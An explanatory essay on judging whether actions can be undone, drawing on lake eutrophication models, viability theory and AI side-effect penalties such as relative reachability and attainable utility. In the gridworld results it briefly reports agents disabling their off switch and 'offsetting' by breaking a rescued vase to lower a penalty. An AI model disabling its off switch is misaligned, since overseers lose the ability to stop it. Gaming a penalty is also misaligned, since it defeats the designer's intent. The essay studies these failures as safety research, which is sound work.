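# Estimating whether an action can be undone: evidence from the collapse and recovery of lakes, fisheries and reefs

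## Hysteresis and what makes an action hard to undo

Hysteresis means that a system changes state at one level of outside pressure but changes back only at a lower one. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics: water can stay liquid below 0 °C, but ice melts at exactly 0 °C. Lakes, fisheries and coral reefs can behave similarly over years or decades, and their managers have long had to judge in advance whether they could undo an action. Designers of artificial agents now have to make the same judgement, because some proposals for making these agents safe penalise actions that make some states unreachable.

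The town of Ely, Minnesota, population about 5,000, ran its wastewater into nearby Shagawa Lake from the late 1800s. Phosphorus in the sewage turned the clear lake eutrophic, meaning overfed with nutrients, green with algae and short of oxygen. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80 per cent. The lake then recovered less than expected, according to *Analysis of Sediment Characteristics and Total Phosphorus Models for Shagawa Lake* (1999), because the mud on its bed had stored phosphorus for decades and was releasing it into the water. The lake was still short of oxygen in 1981, as Meyers notes in *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, an entry in a database of ecological thresholds. More than twenty years after the plant opened, the mud still significantly affected phosphorus levels in the water.

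Whether an agent in Ely's position could have known this before acting depends on what it would have had to measure. A small model of a lake makes the answer fairly exact.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a town council, a fisheries ministry or a computer program. The state is whatever the agent needs to know about the system to work out what could happen next, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. These terms come from the study of artificial agents, but they fit lake management closely. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, describes a lake by two numbers, the phosphorus in the water and the yearly load of phosphorus coming in. The lake's manager can raise or lower the load, but only at a limited speed, because farming habits and infrastructure take time to change. Martin calls the manager's policy a feedback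 law.

### Two states under one load

A driver is an outside pressure on a system, here the phosphorus load. A feedback is a loop in which the effects of a change strengthen or weaken that change. Carpenter and Cottingham (1997), in *Resilience and Restoration of Lakes*, describe a feedback that involves oxygen. When few algae grow, the deep water keeps its oxygen through the summer. In many lakes, this oxygen slows the release of phosphorus from the mud, which keeps algal growth low. If growth rises far enough, bacteria use up the oxygen, the mud releases its phosphorus, and growth rises further.

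Shallow lakes have more loops of this kind. Underwater plants hold the mud down and take up nutrients, as Scheffer explains in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001). In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for those plants to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare mud. The fish also reduce the number of tiny grazing animals that would otherwise control the algae, because the grazers have no plants to hide in.

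A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If its feedback loops are strong enough, a lake has alternative stable states, so it can be clear or turbid under the same nutrient load, depending on its past. A tipping point is the level of the driver at which the current stable state disappears and the system moves to another. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, distinguish this from a threshold, which is a boundary between two stable states and is a value of the system's condition, not of the driver.

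A lake may fail to clear after a clean-up even if it has only one stable state. Carpenter and Cottingham point out that in many cases farm runoff grew while phosphorus from sewage fell. In those lakes, managers had cut one source of phosphorus without reducing the total entering the water.

### The lake model

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, modelled a lake with one state variable and one control. Martin uses a simplified version:

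dP/dt = L − bP + rP^q/(m^q + P^q)

P is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and dP/dt is the rate at which it changes. L is the load from human activity. The term bP is loss, where b is the share of the phosphorus that leaves the water in each time step. The last term is recycling from the mud. Its maximum rate is r, it reaches half that rate when P equals m, and q sets how steeply it rises with P. Martin takes r = m = 1 and q = 8, so recycling rises steeply, from 0.4 per cent of its maximum when P is 0.5 to half when P is 1 and 96 per cent when P is 1.5.

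The lake is at rest when dP/dt is zero, which means

L = bP − P^8/(1 + P^8)

Plotted against P, the right-hand side rises while loss dominates, may dip once recycling switches on, and then rises again. The peak before the dip is the largest load that a clear lake can balance. The bottom of the dip is the smallest load that can keep a turbid lake turbid. Both are places where the slope is zero, so both satisfy

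b = 8P^7/(1 + P^8)^2

For b = 0.8, the two solutions are P = 0.737 and P = 1.247. Substituting these into the expression for L gives a collapse at a load of 0.510 and a recovery at 0.144. Repeating the steps for Martin's other two values of b completes the table.

| Loss rate b | Load at collapse | P just before and after collapse | Load at recovery | Type of lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.229 | 0.66, then 3.07 | −0.377 | irreversible |
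| 0.8 | 0.510 | 0.74, then 1.88 | 0.144 | hysteretic |
| 2 | 1.501 | 0.94, then 1.03 | 1.500 | reversible |

In the middle row, the lake collapses at a load of 0.51. If a manager then halves the load to about 0.25, the phosphorus level falls slightly, from 1.88 to 1.52. Before the collapse, the same load went with a level of 0.31. The lake clears only after the load is cut by 72 per cent. The load can then rise again, up to 0.51, without clouding the lake.

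This lake can turn turbid while the phosphorus load is still below its tipping point. At a steady load of 0.3, the clear state is at P = 0.38, the turbid state is at P = 1.60, and the threshold between them is at P = 1.00. One flood that washes in enough phosphorus to raise P above 1.00 leaves the lake turbid, even though the load is unchanged. Abrams and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping and warn that the usual statistical signs of an approaching tipping point do not precede it.

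With b = 0.4 the recovery load is negative, so someone would have to remove phosphorus from the lake faster than it came in. Stopping the load completely lowers P only from 3.07 to 2.50.

The third lake, with b = 2, has two stable states at loads between 1.5000 and 1.5013, although Martin treats it as having a single low equilibrium at every load. No manager could measure a range that narrow, so the lake is reversible for practical purposes.

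The three labels come from Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, who defined them by how a lake responds when only its phosphorus input is reduced. A reversible lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake needs an extreme cut for a time. An irreversible lake does not recover through such cuts. With Martin's other settings, the boundaries between the types fall at b = 2.03 and b = 0.686, but the recovery load declines steadily as b falls, with no abrupt change at either boundary. This gradual decline supports Rocha and colleagues' criticism that ecologists sort hysteresis into categories that are too rigid.

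A far more detailed model gives a similar result. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports two stable states for loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. The modelled lake recovers only when the load falls to about 35 per cent of the load that made it collapse, compared with 28 per cent in the one-equation model with b = 0.8. Ecologists dispute how many real lakes behave like either model.

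### The phosphorus in the mud

A slow variable changes over years or decades, shifting the tipping points as it changes. Meyers names phosphorus in the sediment as the slow variable at Shagawa Lake. Martin leaves the sediment out for simplicity but notes earlier work in which it mattered when the planning horizon was long enough.

A rough way to add the mud back to the model is to let r grow as phosphorus builds up. In the hysteretic lake with b = 0.8, raising r from 1 to 1.2 barely changes the collapse load, which falls from 0.510 to 0.495, but it lowers the recovery load from 0.144 to about −0.03. Recovery would now require a negative load, so the lake has gone from hysteretic to irreversible, even though it stayed clear throughout. Lecture slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe the same two effects, with phosphorus in the mud weakening the clear state and strengthening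 the turbid one. In this example the second effect is much larger.

An agent monitoring the water would have missed the difference in r. At a load of 0.3, the clear lake holds 0.3755 units of phosphorus when r is 1 and 0.3756 when r is 1.2. There is almost no recycling at low phosphorus, so readings from a clear lake can be used to estimate the loss rate b but provide almost no information about r, which recovery depends on. These numbers come from a steep curve with q = 8, and r would affect the readings more with a gentler curve, but the difficulty is general. For Ely, it means that decades of careful water samples from the clear lake might not have been enough to estimate r, and that the useful evidence was in the mud or in other lakes that had already become turbid.

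Tipping points also cannot be single numbers if they depend on b and r as well as on the load. Abrams and colleagues keep the term "tipping point" because the literature uses it, but they note that most systems have tipping surfaces, made up of all the combinations of conditions at which a system tips. A load that was safe in 1950 may be unsafe in 1970 if b or r has changed, even if the load is the same.

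### Four meanings of "irreversible"

People use "irreversible" to mean at least four things, and an agent that confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

The mildest is slow recovery. Jeppesen and colleagues (2005) found that in most of the lakes they examined where managers had cut the phosphorus load, phosphorus in the water took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new level because the mud kept releasing it. The one-equation lake can also recover slowly, even though it has no phosphorus stored in mud. Starting just after the collapse, P in the hysteretic lake takes about 5 time steps to drop to 0.5 with no load, about 10 with a load of 0.10, and about 36 with a load of 0.14, just under the recovery point. P stays close to 1.25 for most of those 36 steps, so a manager who checked after 20 would probably conclude that the cut had failed.

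Shagawa's long delay in recovering may reflect a store of phosphorus draining slowly out of the mud, which could happen in a lake with only one stable state. The Timberjay's *Testing offers mostly good news for White Iron Chain*, a local newspaper report, takes improving water in the next lake downstream as a sign that the clean-up is still making progress, which is consistent with this explanation. The delay alone is therefore weak evidence for hysteresis, although the database containing Meyers's entry lists the shift as demonstrated.

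Under hysteresis in the strict sense, recovery depends on how far the driver is reduced, and waiting does not help if the reduction is too small. The lake with b = 0.8 stays turbid forever at a load of 0.2 but clears within a few time steps at zero. Ibelings and colleagues (2007) report that a Dutch national policy begun in 1980 substantially reduced phosphorus and algae in a majority of lakes, yet in many cases the water did not become more transparent. Those lakes could be stuck between their two tipping points, or the cuts might not yet have taken full effect. Distinguishing the two explanations requires either more time or a deeper cut.

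In a third sense, a change is irreversible if no available action can undo it. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock's definition of an irreversible lake is limited in this way, since it covers reductions in phosphorus input "alone". A lake that meets this definition can still recover if the manager has other tools. If dredging or some treatment of the mud halves r in the lake with b = 0.4, the ratio of b to r becomes 0.8, the same as in the hysteretic lake, and the lake recovers once the load falls below 0.07. Alternatively, the manager could stop the load and take phosphorus directly out of the water. P would have to come down from 2.50 to 0.94, after which the lake would recover unaided. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, which uses a yearly version of the same model, calls that second figure the critical phosphorus threshold. Rocha and colleagues list dredging and changes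 to the food web among the measures after which lakes can recover. Irreversibility in this sense depends on both the lake and the manager's tools, so an estimate that leaves out the tools is incomplete.

Public statements often mix these meanings. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* has a headline about how long recovery may take, but it quotes the ecologist Stephen Carpenter on what recovery requires. He writes that eutrophication fed by over-fertilised soil is "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". A reader who took only the word "irreversible" from either would not know whether to wait or to change how farmers treat the soil.

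The fourth meaning is permanent loss. When the last members of a species die, no level of the driver brings it back, however long people wait. Abrams and colleagues grade persistence from changes that people can reverse fairly quickly, through those that are costly or difficult to reverse, to those that are "effectively irreversible", and they put both extinctions and the collapse of ice sheets in the last group. This grouping does no harm when planning over a century. But an ice sheet, unlike an extinct species, could return over millennia if the climate allowed it, so its loss is an extreme case of the first two meanings.

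### Sudden and gradual change

A sudden change can be reversible. In the model lake with b = 2, raising the load by 14 per cent, from 1.4 to 1.6, raises phosphorus by 63 per cent, from 0.74 to 1.21. On a chart, the lake would appear to have tipped, but returning the load to 1.4 brings phosphorus back to 0.74 along practically the same path. A hysteretic lake can also recover unaided from a sudden jump. At a load of 0.1, the lake with b = 0.8 has only its clear state, so if a flood clouds it overnight, the phosphorus will drain away again.

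A gradual decline can also be permanent. Suppose hunters take slightly more animals each year than a population produces. The numbers fall by a similar amount every year until none are left. The decline is close to a straight line, with no jump and no second stable state, yet the loss is permanent. This would not count as a tipping point under the criteria of Abrams and colleagues, which require a self-reinforcing feedback and a threshold as well as persistence. Phosphorus also builds up gradually in lake mud, and in the example above it prevented recovery while the water was still clear. An agent can therefore infer little from the shape of a decline about whether it can reverse it. It needs to know what holds the new state in place and which of those things it can change.

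## Specify what must be recoverable, by when and by what means

Whether a town council can undo the pollution of its lake depends partly on how much pollution it must still allow and how long it will wait. The model lake with b = 0.8 will not clear if local farms need a load of 0.2 to stay in business. Cutting the load to 0.1 will still count as a failure if the council allows only five time steps.

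A lake's resilience is its capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep or regain some property. Martin lists six things it depends on. Two of them, the lake's present state and the expected disturbance, describe the situation. The council has to choose the other four: the property it wants back, the time it allows, the controls it may use and the cost it counts.

### How researchers use the word

Environmental scientists often don't state what must be recoverable, by when or by what means. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles in which one or both concepts were important to the argument. Of these, 74.7 per cent gave no definition. Just over half gave a time scale of decades, centuries or millennia, and 18.7 per cent gave no time scale or a vague one. Climate scientists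 tended to name a time scale, while ecologists tended to be vague.

The reviewers found two senses of "irreversible". In the relative sense, a change cannot be reversed within some period that matters to people, though it might reverse later. In the absolute sense, it can never be reversed. Their examples of the absolute sense are extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution, though the last is doubtful because some polluted lakes have at least partly recovered.

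The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the relative sense. In its latest glossary, which Buhr and colleagues reproduce, it defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if recovery "due to natural processes takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest". The previous edition compared the recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state. If a lake turns turbid in two years and clears in twenty, the change is irreversible under the older definition but reversible under the newer one for anyone planning over a century.

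Both versions count only natural recovery, so they leave out controls such as dredging.

### Staying within limits and getting back to them

Viability theory, a branch of control theory developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, has a place for the controls. It starts from a set K of acceptable states. In Martin's study, K has three limits, on the phosphorus in the water P and the yearly load L:

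- P must be at most Pmax = 0.5, or the lake no longer counts as clear.
- L must be at least Lmin = 0.1, or the farms lose money.
- L must be at most Lmax = 1, the legal maximum.

The manager can raise or lower the load by at most 0.1 per time step.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of management keeps the system within K:

Viab(K) = {x in K : some policy keeps the state in K at all later times}

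The capture basin of a target set Z is the set of states from which some course of management reaches Z in finite time:

Capt(Z) = {x : some policy brings the state into Z at some finite time}

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) combines the two. A manager may be able to get back into K briefly before being forced out again. To restore the property for good, the manager has to reach Viab(K), the set of states from which the property can be kept. The states from which the manager can do this are Capt(Viab(K)).

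A state can be within every limit today and still lie outside the kernel. For example, when the lake with b = 0.8 has a load of 0.5 and P = 0.45, P is below its limit of 0.5 but rising. Even if the manager cuts the load at full speed, P passes the limit after about half a time step, peaks at about 0.51, and drops back below the limit roughly 0.9 steps after crossing it. If the manager could cut the load twice as fast, P would peak near 0.49, and the same state would be in the kernel.

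In the lake with b = 0.4, the speed limit on load cuts can determine whether the water stays clear. With P = 0.4 and a load of 0.8, the water is clear and the farms are within the law. If the load could drop to 0.1 at once, the water would stay clear. At 0.1 per step the cut takes seven steps, and P passes 0.8 during the first. Recycling from the mud then dominates, and no load the farms can operate with brings the clear water back. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes a similar state, in which a lake is still clear but the farmers' greatest effort cannot keep it so. An agent that waited for turbid water before judging such a lake would be too late to keep it clear.

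The kernel can also be empty. In the lake with b = 0.4, a steady load of 0.1 holds P at 0.25. If the council required P to stay below 0.2 while the farms still needed a load of 0.1, no state could satisfy both requirements indefinitely. The problem would then be the choice of property, which no change of policy within those limits could fix.

### Computing the two sets on a grid

Martin could work out the kernel of this small model largely by hand. For harder models, the standard method is the Saint-Pierre algorithm, which replaces the continuous range of states with a grid of points. Kittel and colleagues describe it as follows.

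1. Lay a grid over K, with every state in K at most a distance h from some grid point. Choose a short time step Δt and a finite list of controls, such as cutting, holding or raising the load.
2. For each point x and control u, estimate where the system will be after Δt by moving in a straight line to x + f(x, u)Δt, where f gives the rates of change.
3. Count as successors all grid points within h + (Ml/2)Δt² of that place. M is a bound on the size of the region and l limits how sharply f can vary, so the margin allows for the errors of the grid and the straight line.
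4. Delete every point that has no successor left under any control.
5. Repeat step 4 until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining points approximate the kernel.

In the lake, the algorithm first removes points with P just under 0.5 and a high load, because every control takes them over the limit. The next pass removes points that led only to those. To find a capture basin, the algorithm instead starts with the target and keeps adding every point that has a successor already in the set, until none are left to add.

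The grid makes this method computationally demanding. With 100 points per variable and three controls, two variables need 30,000 successor calculations. Adding two more variables, the phosphorus in the mud and in the surrounding soil, raises the number to 300 million. Eight variables would need 3 × 10^16. A coarser grid needs fewer calculations but is less reliable.

The errors also tend to be on the dangerous side, because the margin in step 3 generally makes the computed kernel include some points outside the true one. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that existing grid methods are guaranteed only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid, and may class unsafe states as safe at any real resolution. It proposes a method that errs towards caution at every resolution. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management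 Models* (2009) provides another check by bounding the kernel from outside and inside. The set of states that can be kept acceptable for k steps always contains the kernel, and the kernel contains any set within the limits that management can keep the system inside for ever. An agent that needs to be sure of staying within the limits should rely on the inner set.

### What a return costs

The kernel and the capture basin don't measure how long a recovery takes. Any finite time counts as success, so a lake that clears after 10,000 years is in the capture basin. For the same reason, Kittel and colleagues could legitimately rescale time, which made their computation easier.

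Martin therefore adds a time limit T, which she sets at 50, and a cost. Her simplest cost is the time of crisis, the total time the system spends outside K under a given plan. It is zero if the property is never lost, and infinite if the system is outside K at time T. This version allows no losses to the farms, so any plan that takes the load below 0.1 also has infinite cost. The best plan is then to cut the load to 0.1 as fast as permitted and hold it there.

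Just after its collapse, the lake with b = 0.8 has a load of 0.51 and P = 1.88. The table applies different terms to this state, changing one of Martin's values at a time.

| Terms | Time until P falls to 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's values | 12.5 steps | 12.5 |
| Time limit of 10 | 12.5 steps | infinite |
| Minimum farm load of 0.14 | 38 steps | 38 |
| Minimum farm load of 0.15 | never | infinite |
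| Load changes by at most 0.005 per step | more than 50 steps | infinite |

The two infinite costs at the bottom of the table have different causes. A farm load of 0.15 is above the recovery point of 0.144, so waiting longer would not help. With the slow cuts, the load is still 0.26 when time runs out, but the lake would clear before step 100. A manager told only that the cost is infinite could not tell which case applies, so an estimate should also give the reason.

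Martin defines resilience to a shock as the inverse of the cost of restoring the system afterwards, or as zero if the system cannot return by time T. If the shock could be any size up to some maximum, she uses the worst case. Suppose the same lake is at rest with a load of 0.2 and P = 0.25. A sudden addition of up to 0.25 leaves P within its limit, so the cost is zero and the resilience is infinite. An addition of 0.75 raises P to 1.0. Recovery then takes about 1.7 steps, so the resilience is about 0.6.

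The choice of cost function can also change what the manager should do. Martin's second cost function lets the farms run at a loss for a while. It is a weighted sum of the time with turbid water (weight c1) and the farms' losses (weight c2). In the collapsed lake, cutting the load to zero shortens the turbid period from 12.5 steps to about 8, but keeps the farms below their minimum for about five steps.

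Martin compares two plans for the same lake using two pairs of weights, which reflect how much the council cares about each group of people. When losses are measured by how far the load falls short of 0.1, added up over time, c1 = 0.3 and c2 = 17 give a weighted loss of 9.5 for the zero-load plan and 3.8 for the plan that protects the farms. With c1 = 1.5 and c2 = 5, the zero-load plan has the lower loss, at about 14 against 19.

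Neither function includes the cost of the clean-up. Martin assumes that the institution in charge can afford any permitted change, which may not be true of a poor town.

The calculation also assumes that the lake's parameters are known. Raising the maximum recycling rate r from 1 to 1.2 hardly changes readings from the clear lake, but it changes the first cost in the table from 12.5 to infinite. *Lake eutrophication*, a later study that extends Martin's method, adds phosphorus in the sediment as a third variable and allows some parameters to be uncertain. Its results were sensitive to that uncertainty, and it identified states for which leaving out the sediment is a serious mistake. It used a machine-learning classifier to draw the boundary of the kernel with the extra variable included.

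*A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (De Lara, 2018) defines a state as resilient if some strategy can return the system to an acceptable pattern of behaviour across the uncertainties considered, using only what the manager knows at the time of each decision. This test is stricter and more useful for an agent that must judge before acting. A recovery plan that depends on knowing r fails the test if nobody can learn r until the lake has collapsed.

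### Safe unaided, safe under management, or lost

Two states can both lie in the viability kernel but need different amounts of management. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, distinguish what a system does by default from what it does under management. Some states stay acceptable indefinitely without management. Others stay acceptable only under permanent management, because the system can never reach a state where management could stop. From the worst states, no available management can return the system to an acceptable state, even briefly.

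In the notation above, the states that are safe unaided form the viability kernel computed with the default control alone. The states with no way back are those outside Capt(K). In between are some states from which a manager can bring the system back to K repeatedly but can never keep it there.

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented patch of land where two types of plant compete, each changing the soil to suit itself. People harvest both and want the combined cover to stay above 0.65. Under normal harvesting, the less productive type settles at a cover of about 0.52. If people halve the harvest rate, cover rises to about 0.79, but it falls back once they resume normal harvesting.

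The alternative is to stop harvesting the more productive type for a time while harvesting the other more heavily. Cover drops below the limit during the changeover because the soil suits neither type well. Afterwards, the productive type maintains cover of about 0.79 under normal harvesting. The managers must choose between an acceptable state that permanently depends on their intervention and a bad period followed by an acceptable state that does not. If they choose the second course, they have no way to bring back the less productive type.

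A report that both courses "recover" the land would hide this choice, and also the risk that the harvest limit protects the land only while someone enforces it. An agent that counts a state as recoverable because the agent can maintain it should ask what would happen to that state if the agent were switched off or lost its budget.

Heitzig and colleagues also study a model of people and forest on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), in which managers can change the harvest rate. When the resting point under default harvesting lies within the limits, the system can get from any state to one where it stays within the limits without management. When only the managed resting point lies within them, the population and forest can stay there only under permanent management. When neither does, managers can at best bring the system back within the limits repeatedly, for a while each time, and at some harvest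 rates even that eventually fails.

Their definitions also require that a very small disturbance not change a state's class, so they exclude the exact boundaries of each region. Kittel and colleagues drop this requirement because it makes little difference in computed examples, where the grid already blurs the boundaries.

That blurring can affect the conclusion. Kittel and colleagues ran the Saint-Pierre algorithm on a three-variable model of atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy, with an upper limit on carbon and a lower limit on output. Starting from their rough estimate of the world's present state, the algorithm found that the world could stay within both limits by restraining growth for ever. It could also reach unaided safety by speeding up the energy transition, but only by breaking a limit on the way. They note that this result depends on the grid's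 resolution. A separate analysis of the same model, using reinforcement learning, suggested that the world could reach unaided safety without breaking either limit.

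## Score an action by the states it puts out of reach

Nobody can calculate a restoration cost until someone names the property worth restoring. Researchers who study the side effects of artificial agents have looked for a score that avoids this step, because a designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room cannot list everything in the room that it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score an action by how much it reduces what the agent could still reach afterwards. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step their agent receives

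r − βd(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the baseline state used for comparison. The deviation d measures what the agent has lost relative to the baseline, and β sets how heavily that loss counts. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent may still take an irreversible action that its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

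### Reachability and attainable utility

Reachability measures how surely and how soon an agent could get from state x to state y if it tried:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps taken to reach the state, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99^10, or 0.90. With γ = 1, R is the greatest probability of ever reaching the state.

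Moving between two states can be harder in one direction than the other. At the legal maximum load of 1, phosphorus in the model lake with b = 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 1.87 in about two time steps. The return takes about five steps, even with no load. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner will underestimate the cost of an irreversible outcome if it uses the same distance in both directions. The extra cost it assigns to that outcome has a fixed ceiling, however long the episode lasts, so the planner may choose a risky short route over a safe long one.

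The simplest deviation measure is unreachability:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent cannot get back to the baseline. An agent that has broken one vase therefore pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

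Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Let V_i(s) be the most reward the agent could still collect from s if it pursued goal i from then on. For n goals, the average change in attainable utility is

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_i |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

The designer can generate these auxiliary goals at random. The formula counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, which makes it better able to achieve almost any goal.

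*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) explains why random goals might help. It considers an agent that will learn its true goal later, with a fixed chance p at each step. Until then, the agent's best policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is p/(1 − p) times the average loss of attainable value across its possible goals, compared with a default policy. If a council expects to learn what it wants from a lake in about 20 years, p is 0.05 per year and the weight on the loss is about 0.053. The council would still need to specify which goals it might turn out to have and how likely each is.

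### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state the agent began in. Using it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, which creates an incentive for interference, meaning action to stop events that are not the agent's responsibility.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Penalizing differences from this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by breaking the vase after collecting the reward.

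The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at first, and by the time it falls off and breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase.

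Krakovna and colleagues add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more. One starts from s and another from s′. The value of each state or goal in a rollout is a weighted average:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)[V(s_0) + γV(s_1) + γ²V(s_2) + …]

Here s_k is the state k steps into the rollout, and this γ can differ from the one used for reachability. If an action will reduce V from 1 to 0 after k steps, RV falls by γ^k. With one-year steps, a loss 40 years ahead scores 0.67 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.015 at γ = 0.90.

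*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. Even with rollouts, the stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. The inaction baseline does provide that incentive, and the paper recommends using it with a task reward written so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task itself.

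### Results in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the 2018 measures in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. They trained the agent for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 runs.

In Sushi, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish. In Vase, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls. In Box, the agent must move a box that blocks its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner it can't be moved out of, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. The table lists the measures that produced the unwanted behaviour.

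| Baseline | Sushi: takes the dish | Vase: puts the vase back | Box: traps the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | relative reachability, attainable utility | none | unreachability |
| Inaction | none | all three, in some versions | unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | none | none | unreachability |

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed the Sushi test only because the agent could never return to its starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. In the Vase test, undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting if it counted only losses of reachability, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

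Turner and colleagues tested their agent in five gridworlds, giving it 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting back a rescued vase and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With the stepwise baseline and nine-step rollouts, the attainable-utility agent passed all five tests. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled the switch and put the vase back. That comparison is better evidence about the choice of baseline and whether to count gains than about whether to score states or goals, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their design choices. Five random goals were enough for their agent to pass the crate test.

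These tests show that a score can produce the intended behaviour when its weight is right, but they are weaker evidence that a designer could find that weight in advance. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that performed best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may jump from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm, which could be permanent in a real lake.

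*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much larger worlds, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It noted that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal generated by a neural network. Its agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty in the easiest task, and about 75 and 63 per cent as many in two others. In the fourth, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 11 per cent more reward. An agent trained with a cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent in two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward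 in the fourth. The fourth task is the most relevant to lakes and fisheries because they also change by themselves.

### The way back to a clear lake

At a load of 0.5, the turbid lake with b = 0.8 rests at P = 1.87. Suppose the manager wants P below 0.5 and can cut the load at once, but only to a minimum that the farms need. Counting each time step as a year, the time the return takes is

T = ∫ dP / (0.8P − P^8/(1 + P^8) − L), from P = 0.5 to P = 1.87

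| Minimum load L | Years to return | Reachability, undiscounted | At 0.99 a year | At 0.90 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.13 | 18.4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.14 | 35.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Undiscounted reachability, like the capture basin, does not distinguish 10 years from 36. It does clearly separate the last row from the others, so it is useful for checking whether a deeper cut is necessary.

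A discount of 0.90 almost erases that distinction. The lake that clears in 36 years scores 0.02 and the lake that never clears scores 0. At this rate a return loses half its value for every 6.6 years it takes. At 0.99 the half-life is 69 years, so all four cases get clearly different scores, but a 36-year return still keeps 70 per cent of its value. That is probably far too much for someone who fishes the lake for a living. The choice of γ sets a time scale, much like the time limit T in Martin's restoration cost, but readers can't tell from a reachability score alone which time scale the designer chose.

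Attainable utility depends on the same return times. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if an agent can certainly travel between two states in both directions, and the longer journey takes k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between them by more than

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The greatest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of that. At γ = 0.99, this fraction is 10, 17 and 30 per cent for the first three rows. Scoring by goals instead of states therefore still requires choosing a discount. If the agent has no way back, the bound doesn't apply and a goal could lose almost all its value.

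### Damage that accumulates

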